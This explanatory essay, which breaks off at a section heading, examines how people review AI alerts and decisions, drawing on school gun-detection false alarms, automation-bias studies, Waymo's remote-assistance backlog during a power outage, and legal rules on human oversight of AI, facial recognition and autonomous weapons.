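On December 9, 2025, police rushed to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, after a security system flagged a student's clarinet as a suspected rifle. According to the police report, which News 6 obtained (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025), the student wore camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day and held the clarinet against the shoulder like a rifle.

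Trained employees at ZeroEyes, the company that runs the system, review alerts before the company sends them. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), an officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers reported that a closer look suggested the object might be an instrument. By then, the school was in lockdown and students were hiding in the band room.

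ZeroEyes denied making an error. Its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, said that sending police was better than not sending them, and that schools want an alert even if the reviewer has only "a fraction of a doubt". Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a person with seconds to decide will tend to confirm a computer's report of a gun.

Both explanations may be right, but they call for different remedies. If the alert resulted from time pressure or automation bias, a better review screen could help. If ZeroEyes deliberately tells its reviewers to confirm doubtful cases, even an unbiased reviewer would send many false alerts. That policy may be defensible when a missed gun could lead to a school shooting, but armed police can also endanger students, and a company that counts only missed guns as errors will set the threshold for alerts too low.

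The case also shows that people can have information that a camera system lacks. Teachers at the school presumably knew about the dress-up day, but a reviewer at the company's headquarters had to judge a student in military clothing without knowing about it. Calling the school while police were on their way could have given the reviewer this information without delaying the police.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

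One remedy is to have the operator judge the image before seeing the model's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents first rated mammograms on their own and then reconsidered them with AI output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. An initial judgment therefore makes the AI's influence visible but doesn't prevent automation bias.

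*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the reviewer's first judgment, the AI's result and the reviewer's final decision, then counting the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If seeing the AI's result leads a plant operator to correct eight wrong answers and abandon five right ones, the net gain is only three correct answers. The same review describes an experiment in which 20 people each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their recommendations on whether to take a biopsy were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% accurate afterward.

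A gate can go further and never show the operator the first model's verdict, just as it can hide that verdict from a second model. The operator then loses any useful hint from the first model. An operator who sees only flagged pictures still knows that the model found something, so the plant would need to mix in some pictures that raised no alert.

### What to show and what to ask

The operator, like a second model, should see the original footage as well as any enlarged picture. In the ultrasound experiment, the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, probably because the choice of view changed what the AI received. A reviewer who sees only a crop the software chose faces the same problem. The clarinet case may also support showing the footage. News 6 reports that the correction came from a further review of the school's security cameras, though The Washington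 Post describes a closer look at the flagged image. Neither case directly compares footage with crops, and footage takes longer to watch.

The wording of the question also matters. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and an agent could answer "No" because the vehicle is not a school bus, its lights are off, or its lights are not visible. Only the first two would be reasons to drive on. The question does not mention the stop arms either. A clearer question would be "What are this vehicle's lights and stop arms doing?"

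A neutral question also avoids suggesting an answer. People tend to agree with statements put to them, so "Confirm leak?" may produce more approvals than "What is the pale shape above pump 4?" That tendency can't explain the Austin answer, which was "No". The evidence for neutral wording in a gate comes mainly from general research on questions, and a plant would have to test it on its own alerts.

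Reviewers also need a way to answer "I cannot tell". Otherwise, a guess looks the same in the records as a confident answer. The thyroid review recommends explicit abstention and a route to an expert, but it does not show how much these measures help. The answer must also lead to a safe fallback, which in Austin would have meant keeping the car stopped while someone else looked. Operators might overuse this option because they want to avoid responsibility, so the plant should track how often each one chooses it.

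For pump 4, the review screen could change as follows:

| Part of the screen | Simple version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | One enlarged still | The original frames, footage from before and after, and the vent schedule |
| Model's verdict | "Leak, confidence 87%" | Hidden until the operator has answered |
| Question | "Confirm leak?" | "What is the pale shape above pump 4?" |
| Answers | Confirm or reject | Gas, steam, something else, or cannot tell |
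| No answer in time | The valve stays open | The pumps slow down and a second operator gets the call |

### Two reviewers and planted tests

The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications. A second reviewer can catch some of the first one's mistakes if neither sees the other's answer, but as with two models, correlated errors reduce the benefit. If each operator wrongly approves 10% of false alerts and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both approve 5.5% of false alerts, about half as many as one operator alone. The correlation may be high because both operators see the same smudge. Requiring two approvals also blocks more alerts about real leaks.

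Planted test cases can help reviewers who miss targets because they are rare. Airport security software, for example, inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterward that the threat was a test. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

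If the plant added 20 recorded leaks to its 109 weekly alerts, the share of alerts that show a leak would rise from 8% to about 22%. The tests would also measure how often each operator misses a leak, but slowly, because an operator who missed 2 of 20 could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Too many recorded leaks could make operators approve more false alerts, which is the change in judgment that the breast screening researchers warn about. The software must keep test cases separate from the valve controls, and a real alert must interrupt a test.

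### Time and authority to refuse

None of these remedies helps an operator who has no time to use them. In the eye-tracking study, readers spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more AI marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none. If a plant adds footage, a second opinion and a neutral question to a ten-second review, operators may only guess faster. If the hazard allows no more than ten seconds, the designers should use an automatic check and involve the operator afterward.

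Operators also need the authority to refuse. If managers question every rejected alert but never a wrong approval, operators will learn to approve. Stanislav Petrov's doubts about the Soviet missile warning in 1983 helped only because he could report them. At the plant, an operator should be able to reject a closure or keep the pumps slowed without having to persuade a manager. The company should treat a reasonable refusal as part of the job, even if it turns out to be wrong.

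### Safeguard or formality

People who favor human review point to cases like Petrov's. A reviewer may know that a particular pump vents steam every morning, and can call a colleague or notice that the situation makes no sense. People can also recognize a new kind of error before anyone has written a rule for it.

Critics argue that human review is often mainly a formality. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

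Both sides could cite the fatal Uber crash in 2018. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some responsibility, since the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her. But Uber had given one person the tiring task of watching a system that rarely needed intervention, and its software did not alert her when it began its one-second delay.

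Whether a particular review is a formality is partly a measurable question. As before, let s be the share of real leaks that the operator approves and f the share of false alerts. If s and f are equal, the operator's answer carries no information about the leak. Suppose an operator approves 98% of real leaks and 95% of false alerts. With the plant's earlier figures, the average loss for a typical alert is

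0.083 × 0.02 × 20 + 0.917 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.02 ≈ 0.92,

about the same as closing the valve with no review. An operator who approves 95% of real leaks and 5% of false alerts reduces the loss to 0.15. Both operators might have the same job title and the same button.

The critics are therefore right that requiring a human reviewer guarantees very little, but the evidence doesn't support removing reviewers everywhere. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study were not swayed by the AI's false findings, and better screens can give less experienced reviewers more information. A company that cannot show a clear difference between s and f should not present the review as a safeguard, or hold the reviewer solely responsible when the review fails.

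Assigning blame fairly also requires good records. The plant should store what the operator saw, the exact question the operator was asked, the time available and the answer. After a wrong closure, investigators could then tell whether the operator ignored clear evidence or had only ten seconds to judge an unclear image.

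## Delay, overload and delivery of the verdict

An operator with good footage and a clear question may still need a minute to answer, and gas may be escaping from pump 4 meanwhile. The plant's designers have to decide what the system does while it waits, what it does if no answer comes, and how the answer reaches the valve.

### While the system waits

While a system waits for a check, it can continue as before, slow down, stop, or carry out the action at once and reverse it if the check fails, but each option is dangerous in some situations.

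| While waiting | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A driverless car asks about a lane closure far ahead | The car asks whether the object in its lane is a person |
| Slow down | The pumps slow, so less gas reaches the suspected leak | A car slows on a highway with fast traffic behind it |
| Stop | A car stops in a parking lot | A car stops on a railroad crossing |
| Act, then reverse | A train brakes and starts again after an inspection | Police hold a student at gunpoint and then learn of the mistake |

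The fallback therefore has to depend on where the system is and what it is doing. For example, a car should resolve any uncertainty about a railroad crossing before it reaches the tracks, and stay off them until there is room for it on the far side.

Asking a person early leaves more options. At 10 meters per second (about 22 miles per hour), a car travels 300 meters in the 30 seconds a person might take to answer. If it detects the problem only 60 meters away, it has six seconds, so it will have to slow down or stop before most answers arrive.

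In engineering, a "minimal risk condition" is a state in which a driverless car can safely remain, such as parked at the roadside. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He thinks a car that keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits belongs at level 4 of the industry's scale, where the car handles its own fallback. He argues that a car that pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not may belong at level 3, where the car can still need a human to take over.

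Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull off the road if they cannot reach a remote agent in time. The office noted in its report that this assumes the car can get to the roadside without the agent's help.

### Timeouts and defaults

A timeout is the longest a system will wait for a verdict, and the default is what the system does when that time runs out. Every gate has a default, even if nobody chose it. For example, if the plant's software keeps waiting, the valve stays open.

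Let h be the chance that an answer arrives in the next minute, V the loss that an answer would prevent compared with the default, and w the harm done by waiting another minute. Waiting is worthwhile while

hV > w.

Suppose the plant closes the valve by default. For the typical alert, the average loss is then 0.92 units, and an answer from a good operator reduces it to about 0.13, so V is 0.79. Only one alert in twelve is real, so if each minute of delay adds 1 unit of harm when the leak is real, w is about 0.083. The plant should then keep waiting as long as the chance of an answer in the next minute is above roughly 10%.

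The chance that the operator will still answer, h, usually falls as time passes. An operator at the desk will probably answer within a minute, so three minutes of silence suggest that nobody is there. If the connection has failed, h is zero and the system should go to its default immediately. The operator's screen should therefore send a receipt for each request, so that the software can distinguish a slow answer from a request that never arrived.

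Closing the valve is a suitable default only if the pressure is low enough. On a line that supplies a hospital, it may be better to keep the pumps running slowly and call a second operator. Operators also need to know the default for each action, since it determines whether the valve closes if they don't respond.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and some of the late answers added to traffic congestion.

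Fortune reported that some cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. One resident described five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. It resumed service the next afternoon.

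Each request for confirmation may have been sensible on its own, since a wrong decision at an intersection can cause a crash. But the harm from waiting depends on how many other cars have requests pending. A confirmation that takes half a minute on an ordinary day can take much longer during an outage, and the car may block the street while it waits.

Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It began giving cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", which presumably means that they request confirmation less often. This is a reasonable remedy, because the outage information leaves less uncertainty for an agent to resolve. But Waymo also noted that police had to direct traffic at some intersections. A car that applies the four-way-stop rule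 there without requesting confirmation could drive against an officer's signals if it doesn't recognize them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the company before it published this account. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads. Information about power outages might not help much then, since the streets could be damaged.

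Smith suggested several possible causes, which he labeled as speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected the agents' advice, or the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog shows that the agents had more requests than they could answer promptly, but it doesn't rule out the other problems.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

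Outsiders cannot easily judge how much spare capacity such a service has. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned in February 2026 refused to disclose how often agents intervene. The report comes from one senator's office, not a Senate committee, but this finding is based on the companies' own replies.

Waymo did disclose that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Senator Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the industry's practices and is also preparing legislation.

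The companies that answered the question about network delay reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 10 meters per second travels 5 meters. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no established limit for remote advice. The companies' figures exclude the time a request waits for a free agent, which can be far longer.

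A queue can form quickly when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. For example, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 a minute. The number of agents comes from Waymo's staffing figures, but the 30 seconds is invented.

| | Ordinary day | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Time between requests from each car | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Requests per minute from 3,000 cars | 75 | 300 |
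| Requests that agents can answer per minute | 140 | 140 |
| Growth of the backlog per minute | None | 160 |
| Requests waiting after 15 minutes | Almost none | 2,400 |
| Time needed to answer the waiting requests | Almost none | About 17 minutes |

The backlog would also outlast the outage. If the rate returned to 75 requests a minute after those 15 minutes, the agents could reduce the backlog by only 65 a minute and would need another 37 minutes to clear it.

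The table assumes that cars keep sending requests at the same rate while they wait. If waiting cars send no new requests, the backlog levels off at 1,600 cars, more than half the fleet, because the other 1,400 make only 140 requests a minute.

### Why the average load misleads

On the ordinary day, the agents are busy only 54% of the time. That margin would be comfortable if the cars sent requests independently. The number of requests per minute would then typically vary by about 9 (the square root of 75) around the average of 75, and would practically never exceed 140.

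But an outage gives many cars the same problem at once. Adding a 15-minute outage to an ordinary day raises the daily average only from 75 to about 77 requests a minute, so a manager who looked only at that average would hardly notice the outage. A company should instead estimate how many cars a single event could affect and how many requests they would send in the first few minutes.

The plant has the same problem on a smaller scale. At five minutes each, its usual 16 alerts a day take an operator only 80 minutes. But on a cold morning steam might be visible at 20 pumps at once, and the last alert would then wait more than an hour and a half.

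### Sharing answers and setting priorities

Because the requests have a common cause, one answer can sometimes serve several cars. If ten cars were waiting at the same dark intersection, one agent could tell all of them that the signal had no power. In the outage example, the agents could keep up if each answer served just over two cars on average (300/140 ≈ 2.1).

The drawback of sharing an answer is that a wrong one reaches every car. If agents are wrong 1% of the time, the average number of cars that receive wrong advice is the same whether ten cars get separate answers or share one. But separate answers would hardly ever mislead all ten cars at once, while a shared answer would do so 1% of the time. Sharing a fact, such as "this signal has no power", is safer than sharing a command, such as "go", because each car still has to check for pedestrians and other traffic.

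Batching means an agent handles several similar requests together but still answers each one. If an agent could deal with five requests from the same street in one minute instead of two and a half minutes, 70 agents could answer 350 requests a minute. But the first car may have to wait for the batch to fill, and an agent who approves five pictures in a row may look carefully at only the first.

A standard scheduling rule is to divide the harm that each minute of waiting does by the number of minutes the agents need to answer the request, and to answer the request with the highest result first. Suppose one request adds 6 units of harm per minute and takes two minutes to answer, while another adds 4 units per minute and takes 30 seconds. The results are 3 and 8, so the quick request should go first. The longer one then waits 30 seconds, which adds 3 units of harm. In the opposite order, the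 quick request would wait two minutes, which would add 8 units.

The harm should include delays to other vehicles. Smith noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others during the outage, and suggested that agents might need to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately could send an agent to a car that is still blocked. Smith also warned that poor handling of requests can cause "spiraling delays", worse than the shortage of agents alone would produce.

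Prioritizing requests does not increase the number that agents can answer. When 300 requests arrive each minute and agents can answer only 140, low-priority cars may never get an answer, so they still need a timeout and a safe default. The company also has to reduce the number of requests. It could stop accepting new trips once the queue reached 700 requests, which is five minutes of work. In the example, this would happen less than four and a half minutes into the outage. Such a fixed rule would meet Koopman's demand for an earlier suspension without relying on a manager to recognize the emergency.

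### A canceled alert at Kenwood High School

A quick, correct verdict is useless if it does not reach the people who must act on it. On October 20, 2025, four students were waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's gun-detection software raised an alert about one of them, Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of chips.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the school district's timeline:

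| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The review had therefore produced the right verdict 11 minutes before the principal's report and 17 minutes before the police arrived.

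The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. According to their complaint, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's own reviewers passed the alert on without noticing the mistake. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes the students' account of what followed: eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, then handcuffed and searched all four, but found no weapon. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

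Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the case in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the investigation found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and had not identified the bag alone as a threat. Allen is Black, and his grandfather has questioned whether race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the alert, but the grandfather was not convinced.

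According to the inspector general, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. Doing this on a phone could cause a user to overlook the separate cancellation message. The principal told investigators that they noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking with police. The students' complaint puts more blame on the principal. It alleges that the principal never acknowledged the cancellation, and that they forwarded a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active.

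The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. After the lawsuit, a spokesperson said that Omnilert was reviewing it and was "truly sorry" for the fear the students and their families had experienced, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

The complaint also says more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives. According to Matthews, the inspector general found only that fewer than 1% of the alerts Omnilert forwarded required notifying the police. Some of the rest involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Either way, an alert usually ended without a call to the police, so the procedures should have treated cancellation as the normal outcome.

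### Getting the verdict to whoever acts

The district sent a cancellation, and a police representative had helped to cancel the alert. The inspector general counted 15 recipients of the original notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. But according to the complaint, the officers who went to the school had not seen the cancellation. The request had reached them instead through the principal, the school's officer and the precinct. By then it described "a suspicious person with a weapon", which would give an officer no reason to look for a canceled camera alert.

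Sending a correction to everyone is unreliable because each recipient has to notice it. If each of 15 people had an independent 5% chance of overlooking it, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

With three recipients, it would be 14%. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. Investigators also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see an alert in the same format.

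Checking the alert's current status immediately before acting is more dependable. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. These proposals come from one side of a lawsuit, but they address the failure that the inspector general described. A screenshot does not update when an alert is cancelled, so it should carry an alert number that the dispatcher can look up.

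The cancellation also has to reach officers who are already on their way. At the plant, the software should be able to withdraw a closure command until the valve starts to move. After that, a cancellation has to start a separate recovery procedure, since reopening the valve may not be safe.

One role must have the authority to approve or cancel. Under the school district's rule, its safety department validates or cancels alerts, and other staff receive them only "for awareness". But the dispatch process did not enforce this rule, so a person without that authority could still set off an armed response. The plant could enforce its own rule by having the valve controller accept a closure command only with a valid approval from the operator on duty. The authority should belong to the role, so it passes to the next operator when the shift changes.

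The Lawyers' Committee suggests that designated reviewers should have to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That makes sense when the only evidence is the picture they have already rejected, but applying the rule strictly could be dangerous, because reviewers and software can both make mistakes. Matthews describes another lawsuit, which alleges that Omnilert failed to detect a gun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. New evidence, such as a witness or a second picture, should open a new alert with its own review. An immediate threat should go straight to the police. If a principal sees a student with a gun, nobody should have to persuade the safety department first.

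### When an approval expires

An approval applies to the scene that the reviewer saw, which may change before the system acts. Suppose a street scene changes in some important way every ten minutes on average, at random times. The chance that a picture is still accurate after t minutes is then

e^(−t/10).

After the 17-minute wait in the outage example, the chance that the car is still there is only about 18%. An agent who answered each request from its original picture would mostly be judging outdated scenes. The software should therefore fetch a new picture when the agent opens the request, and drop the request if the car has moved on.

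The answer also needs a time limit. If the company wants at least a 95% chance that the scene is unchanged when the car acts, the approval has to expire after about 31 seconds. A busier scene needs a shorter limit. But if the limit is too short, approvals expire before the car can act on them, and the repeated requests make the queue longer.

A visible change should cancel the approval before its time limit expires. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey's office that its cars would not act on guidance from stale images if it "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This protects only against changes the car can recognize, so the time limit is still necessary.

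Rejections should expire as well. If an operator decides at 2 p.m. that the plume above pump 4 is steam, that decision should not silence a new alert at 3 p.m. The software can show the earlier verdict once the operator has judged the new picture.

For the plant, an approval to close the valve could contain the following information:

| Part of the approval | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
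| Command | Close the valve at pump 4 once | Another controller uses the same approval again |
| Evidence | Pictures from 14:02:10 to 14:02:20 | Someone applies the approval to a later alert |
| Authority | Control room operator on duty | A person who received the alert only for information starts the closure |
| Expiry | 14:03:00, or as soon as the pressure reaches 70 bar | The valve closes after conditions have changed |
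| Status | Active, used or withdrawn | The valve closes after a cancellation |

The valve controller reads all five parts just before it moves the valve. If the approval has expired, the pumps stay slow and the software sends the operator a new request with new pictures. That request should go ahead of routine ones, or the next approval could also arrive too late.

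## What laws and AI providers require

A plant's owner can mostly decide who approves a valve closure, but the law may require a human check for some other actions, such as identifying a person by their face. Governments also have policies on autonomous weapons, and AI companies set conditions for customers who use their models. These rules differ in which actions they cover, who must check those actions and what happens if nobody does.

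### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Its Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring and AI used as a safety component in the supply of gas, water and electricity. The camera system at pump 4 would probably count as high-risk if it protected a public gas supply, but its status inside a chemical plant is less clear.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks", which allows for stricter checks where the risks are greater.

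Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. A plant could have an operator monitor the system and use a stop button to intervene, and still comply.

The article also mentions automation bias by name, requiring the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This is a modest requirement, because clinicians in the chest X-ray research followed wrong AI advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable. A provider could meet the requirement with a training course and still display "Leak, confidence 87%" above a "Confirm" button.

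Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that breaches its duties under this article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

As of December 2026, none of this applies yet, so a company that ignores Article 14 faces no fine under it. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, it is August 2, 2028, according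 to Leaseurope, a trade federation.

### Two people for one face

The strictest part of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces or other features with a database, usually at a distance and without their participation. Nobody may act on a match until two or more people, each of them qualified and authorized for the task, have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

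The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the authorities most likely to detain someone because of a match. Other parts of the Act still prohibit police from relying solely on such a system's output to make a decision that harms a person's legal position.

The Act gives little guidance on how independent the two people must be. According to the recital that explains the rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may work for the same organization, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital also suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record the two checks. "Separately" could mean that neither person sees the other's answer, but the Act doesn't specify this.

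Face searches make shared mistakes particularly likely. Suppose police search a database of one million people for a suspect who is not in it, and the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000. The search returns

1,000,000 / 100,000 = 10 people,

all of them innocent. They are also the ten people in the database who look most like the suspect to the software, so two officers who compare the same photographs have an unusually hard task. A phone record that places one of the ten in another city would be a better check than a third officer.

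### A face match and an arrest

Some US rules require evidence beyond a facial recognition match. Under a 2020 Washington State law, a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard police must meet to make an arrest. Maryland went further in 2024 by requiring additional evidence that police obtained independently of the match.

The case of Robert Williams in Detroit shows why the source of the extra evidence matters. In 2018, a man stole watches from a store, and police later ran a face search on a still from the surveillance video. The search returned an old driver's license photo of Williams. The report that came with the match stated that the match was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for arrest.

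Detectives then showed a set of photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The contractor had formally confirmed the match, but only by comparing the same video with a photograph of a man the software had selected because he resembled the thief. The confirmation therefore added almost no new information about who took the watches.

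Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime before they hold the lineup. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

If police skip the check, the person arrested can sue and a court may reject the evidence, but both remedies come after the arrest. The rules also apply only to facial recognition, so they would not have covered the gun alert at Kenwood High School.

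### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems. In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This phrase does not by itself require a person to approve each strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that operators do not have to be in constant control and that the standard has no agreed definition. In 2016, US diplomats at the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. A commander could arguably exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, without seeing what the weapon hits.

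The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* shows that the weapons the Directive covers include those with a human on the loop, who can halt an attack, and those that select and attack targets with no further human action. The Directive sets out how the military can get permission to build and use the second kind, rather than banning it. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official maintains that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

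US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Some weapons do not need this review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. They also include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle one target at a time. The military has accepted less checking of these defensive systems because, as with a car's emergency brake, there is no time to wait for a remote person to respond.

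The Directive also requires a weapon to stop or get more input from the operator if it cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area. Just Security gives an example that this rule may not settle. A commander approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At the plant, this would be like using an approval for pump 4 to close whichever valve now has steam above it.

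Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Directive for leaving its central terms as unclear as in the 2012 version. The Directive is also an internal policy, so outsiders can do little if the military ignores it, although the laws of war still apply.

### Changes to the weapons rules in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days and then review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, so the update was due in early September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the Directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but it does not require a human to approve each attack. Its main aim is to speed up the military's use of AI.

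On June 10, a Senate committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the phrase about human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

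These details would make the phrase easier to enforce, but they would not require approval for each strike. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to establish that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

The House version would cover an earlier step by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This matters because a person who approves every strike may still be following a model's list of targets. Both texts were committee drafts with no legal force.

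The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021, it has called for a ban on those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration and area, human supervision, and a way to switch the weapon off in time. Even these rules would not require a person to approve every attack on an object, but they would set firmer boundaries than the word "appropriate" does.

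In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement supporting "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security attributes the lack of one partly to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. It also considers "meaningful human control" about as ambiguous as the American phrase, so a treaty would need to define the term to be of much use.

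### Remote advice to driverless cars

The rules for remote assistance are less developed. In the United States, companies decide how much network delay is safe, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In March 2026, Markey announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for network delay, remote agents' location and qualifications, and what companies must report.

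Limits on location or delay probably would not have prevented the school bus incident in Austin. The agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan, and a slow connection did not cause the error. Stricter qualifications might have helped, depending on why the agent made the mistake. A reporting rule would be more useful if it covered wrong answers as well as the number of requests, because regulators could then compare how well different companies' agents perform.

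In January 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced another of his bills, the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report miles traveled, injuries and unplanned stops. This data would reveal events like the San Francisco outage, but probably not a case in which an agent wrongly told a car to drive on and nobody got hurt.

A California law passed in 2024, which takes effect in July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must also give emergency workers a way to talk to a remote person, and direct its cars away from an area within two minutes of an official emergency message. The time limit is unusually specific, but it concerns emergencies and not the quality of the advice that agents give to cars.

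Federal regulators treat a failed remote check as a possible safety defect in the vehicle, so they can investigate the car and press for a recall, as they did over school buses. This gives companies a reason to fix a pattern of wrong answers, but only once someone has noticed it.

### Diagnosis without a clinician

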